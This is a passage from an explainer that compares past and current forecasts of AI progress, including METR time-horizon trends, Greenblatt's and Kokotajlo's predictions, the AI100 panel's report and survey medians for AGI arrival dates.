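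These people could all be right even if every benchmark saturates. A model might, for example, pass any test that fits in one session but never learn a job over several months as a new employee does. Test results can still undermine their reasons. If a critic says language models can't reach AGI because they can't handle unfamiliar problems, the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture counts against that reason.

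The claim is also getting harder to test because the systems keep changing. The survey asked about "current approaches" when large-scale reinforcement learning was fairly new. If a system in 2035 reached AGI with a language model, a learned memory and a method nobody has invented yet, LeCun and his opponents could both say they were right.

### Deadlines that passed

Optimists have missed deadlines too. Marcus's essay opens with Hinton telling a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously read scans better than they do within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 no radiologist had lost a job to it. But job losses aren't quite what Hinton had predicted, since software can read images well without being able to do the rest of a radiologist's work. For instance, Marcus pointed out that these systems mostly ignored the written patient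 history.

Greenblatt openly graded his own expectations for 2025. At the start of that year, he thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours by August. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was only about 2.3 hours. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 days but much slower than his fast scenario required. Greenblatt cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research from 25 to 15 percent for the start of 2029, and from 50 to 45 percent for the start of 2033.

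He then predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years, and this turned out to be too slow. Six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for GPT-5 on the same enlarged set of tasks:

forecast growth = 2^(182 ÷ 170) ≈ 2.1 times

actual growth ≈ 12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 times

Both horizons have wide margins of error, so this comparison alone doesn't prove much. But Claude Mythos Preview also came in above the forecast.

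Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that by the start of 2028 a model would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time, which he calculated would take a doubling every 96 days. Mythos had an 80 percent horizon of about four hours in spring 2026. A working month of roughly 167 hours is 5.4 doublings longer, and about 640 days remained:

640 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 119 days per doubling

That is close to the four-month average since GPT-4. The milestone he considered unlikely in August 2025 was roughly on trend by the following spring, though METR's test could hardly measure tasks that long. He also expected the full automation of research engineering to take at least another year after that milestone, and more likely two.

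He was right about pretraining. He noted that it seemed to bring weaker returns than before and that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pretrained model. OpenAI's loss figures later confirmed that pretraining had stalled.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, had expected faster growth. Greenblatt reports that Kokotajlo saw about a 35 percent chance that doubling times would average 85 days, half of 170, on the way to month-long tasks. Greenblatt's own estimate was 10 or 15 percent. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated a doubling time of four to four and a half months, which is between 85 and 170 days. Naam calls many of these forecasters' predictions "stunningly accurate", though he thinks their curves badly overstate how long AI can work alone inside companies.

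Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a more demanding forecast, which Anthropic made in March 2025. It predicted "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt was skeptical. By December 2026 the forecast looked much better in mathematics than he might have guessed, but it covers most disciplines, not just mathematics. In November, METR still thought that AI couldn't make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The forecast will probably turn out to be wrong, though a few months remain.

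### Why both sides went wrong

Predictions of a stall have mostly failed because people saw one technique reaching its limits and concluded that the whole field was. This happened in 2022 with larger versions of GPT-3 and in late 2024 with the reports about pretraining. Both times the reports had some basis, but developers moved money and people to a method that could still be improved. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who found that AI insiders expect to need several new discoveries before AGI and, judging by the past rate, expect to make them. That expectation is reasonable, but it depends on how many new ideas researchers will find, which nobody can measure in advance.

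Optimists have mostly gone wrong by inferring from AI's test results that it could do a job, as Hinton did in his advice about radiologists, or by predicting that an already fast trend would soon speed up a lot. Extending a measured trend has worked better, and when such forecasts missed, they often underestimated progress, as Greenblatt's figure of 170 days did. But this method works only while the trend holds, so we can't use this record to predict when the trend will change.

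Vague predictions are the hardest to grade. Claims in 2012, 2018 and 2022 that deep learning was approaching a wall are hard to disprove, because the wall could always be a little further off. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more useful because it names a date. It also describes progress as slow and incremental, with only moderate improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from there to o3-mini. That description has held up poorly, but the prediction could still come true.

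### What forecasters expect now

The most prominent recent warning comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel for the November 2026 edition. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel thinks developers who build models with ever more data and computing are running short of new, high-quality text, and that computing for leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. It also says AI "is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't show up in economic statistics or company returns.

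*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's view that few people foresaw the past five years and that the next five should be just as surprising if the pace holds. The panel doesn't predict that progress will stop. Giving models more time to reason also takes more computing, so the panel is partly describing a change in where companies use their chips.

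The AI100 panel's account fits 2023 to 2025 better than 2026. Twelve days after the panel published its report, OpenAI's chart showed that pretraining had been improving much faster since February. The panel had warned that the report would be "out of date by the time you read it". Earlier in the year, Stanford's annual AI Index gave a different impression, which Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* summarizes as "AI isn't plateauing", though the index also found that models could read an ordinary clock only about half the time. The two reports don't contradict each other, because the index measures what models can do, while the panel considered whether one way of improving them can continue.

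Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record on other questions). The website Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who takes part.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
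| The institute's experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder set of tests, including the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |

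The institute's AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its panel put the median chance of that at 80 percent, so the experts' chance of seeing AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect its benchmark forecasts to be too low, but a weaker reason to move the AGI date earlier, because professional work includes much that benchmarks don't measure.

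Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He will have been wrong if the best models are still gaining about 14 index points a year at the end of 2028 and companies haven't deliberately held them back.
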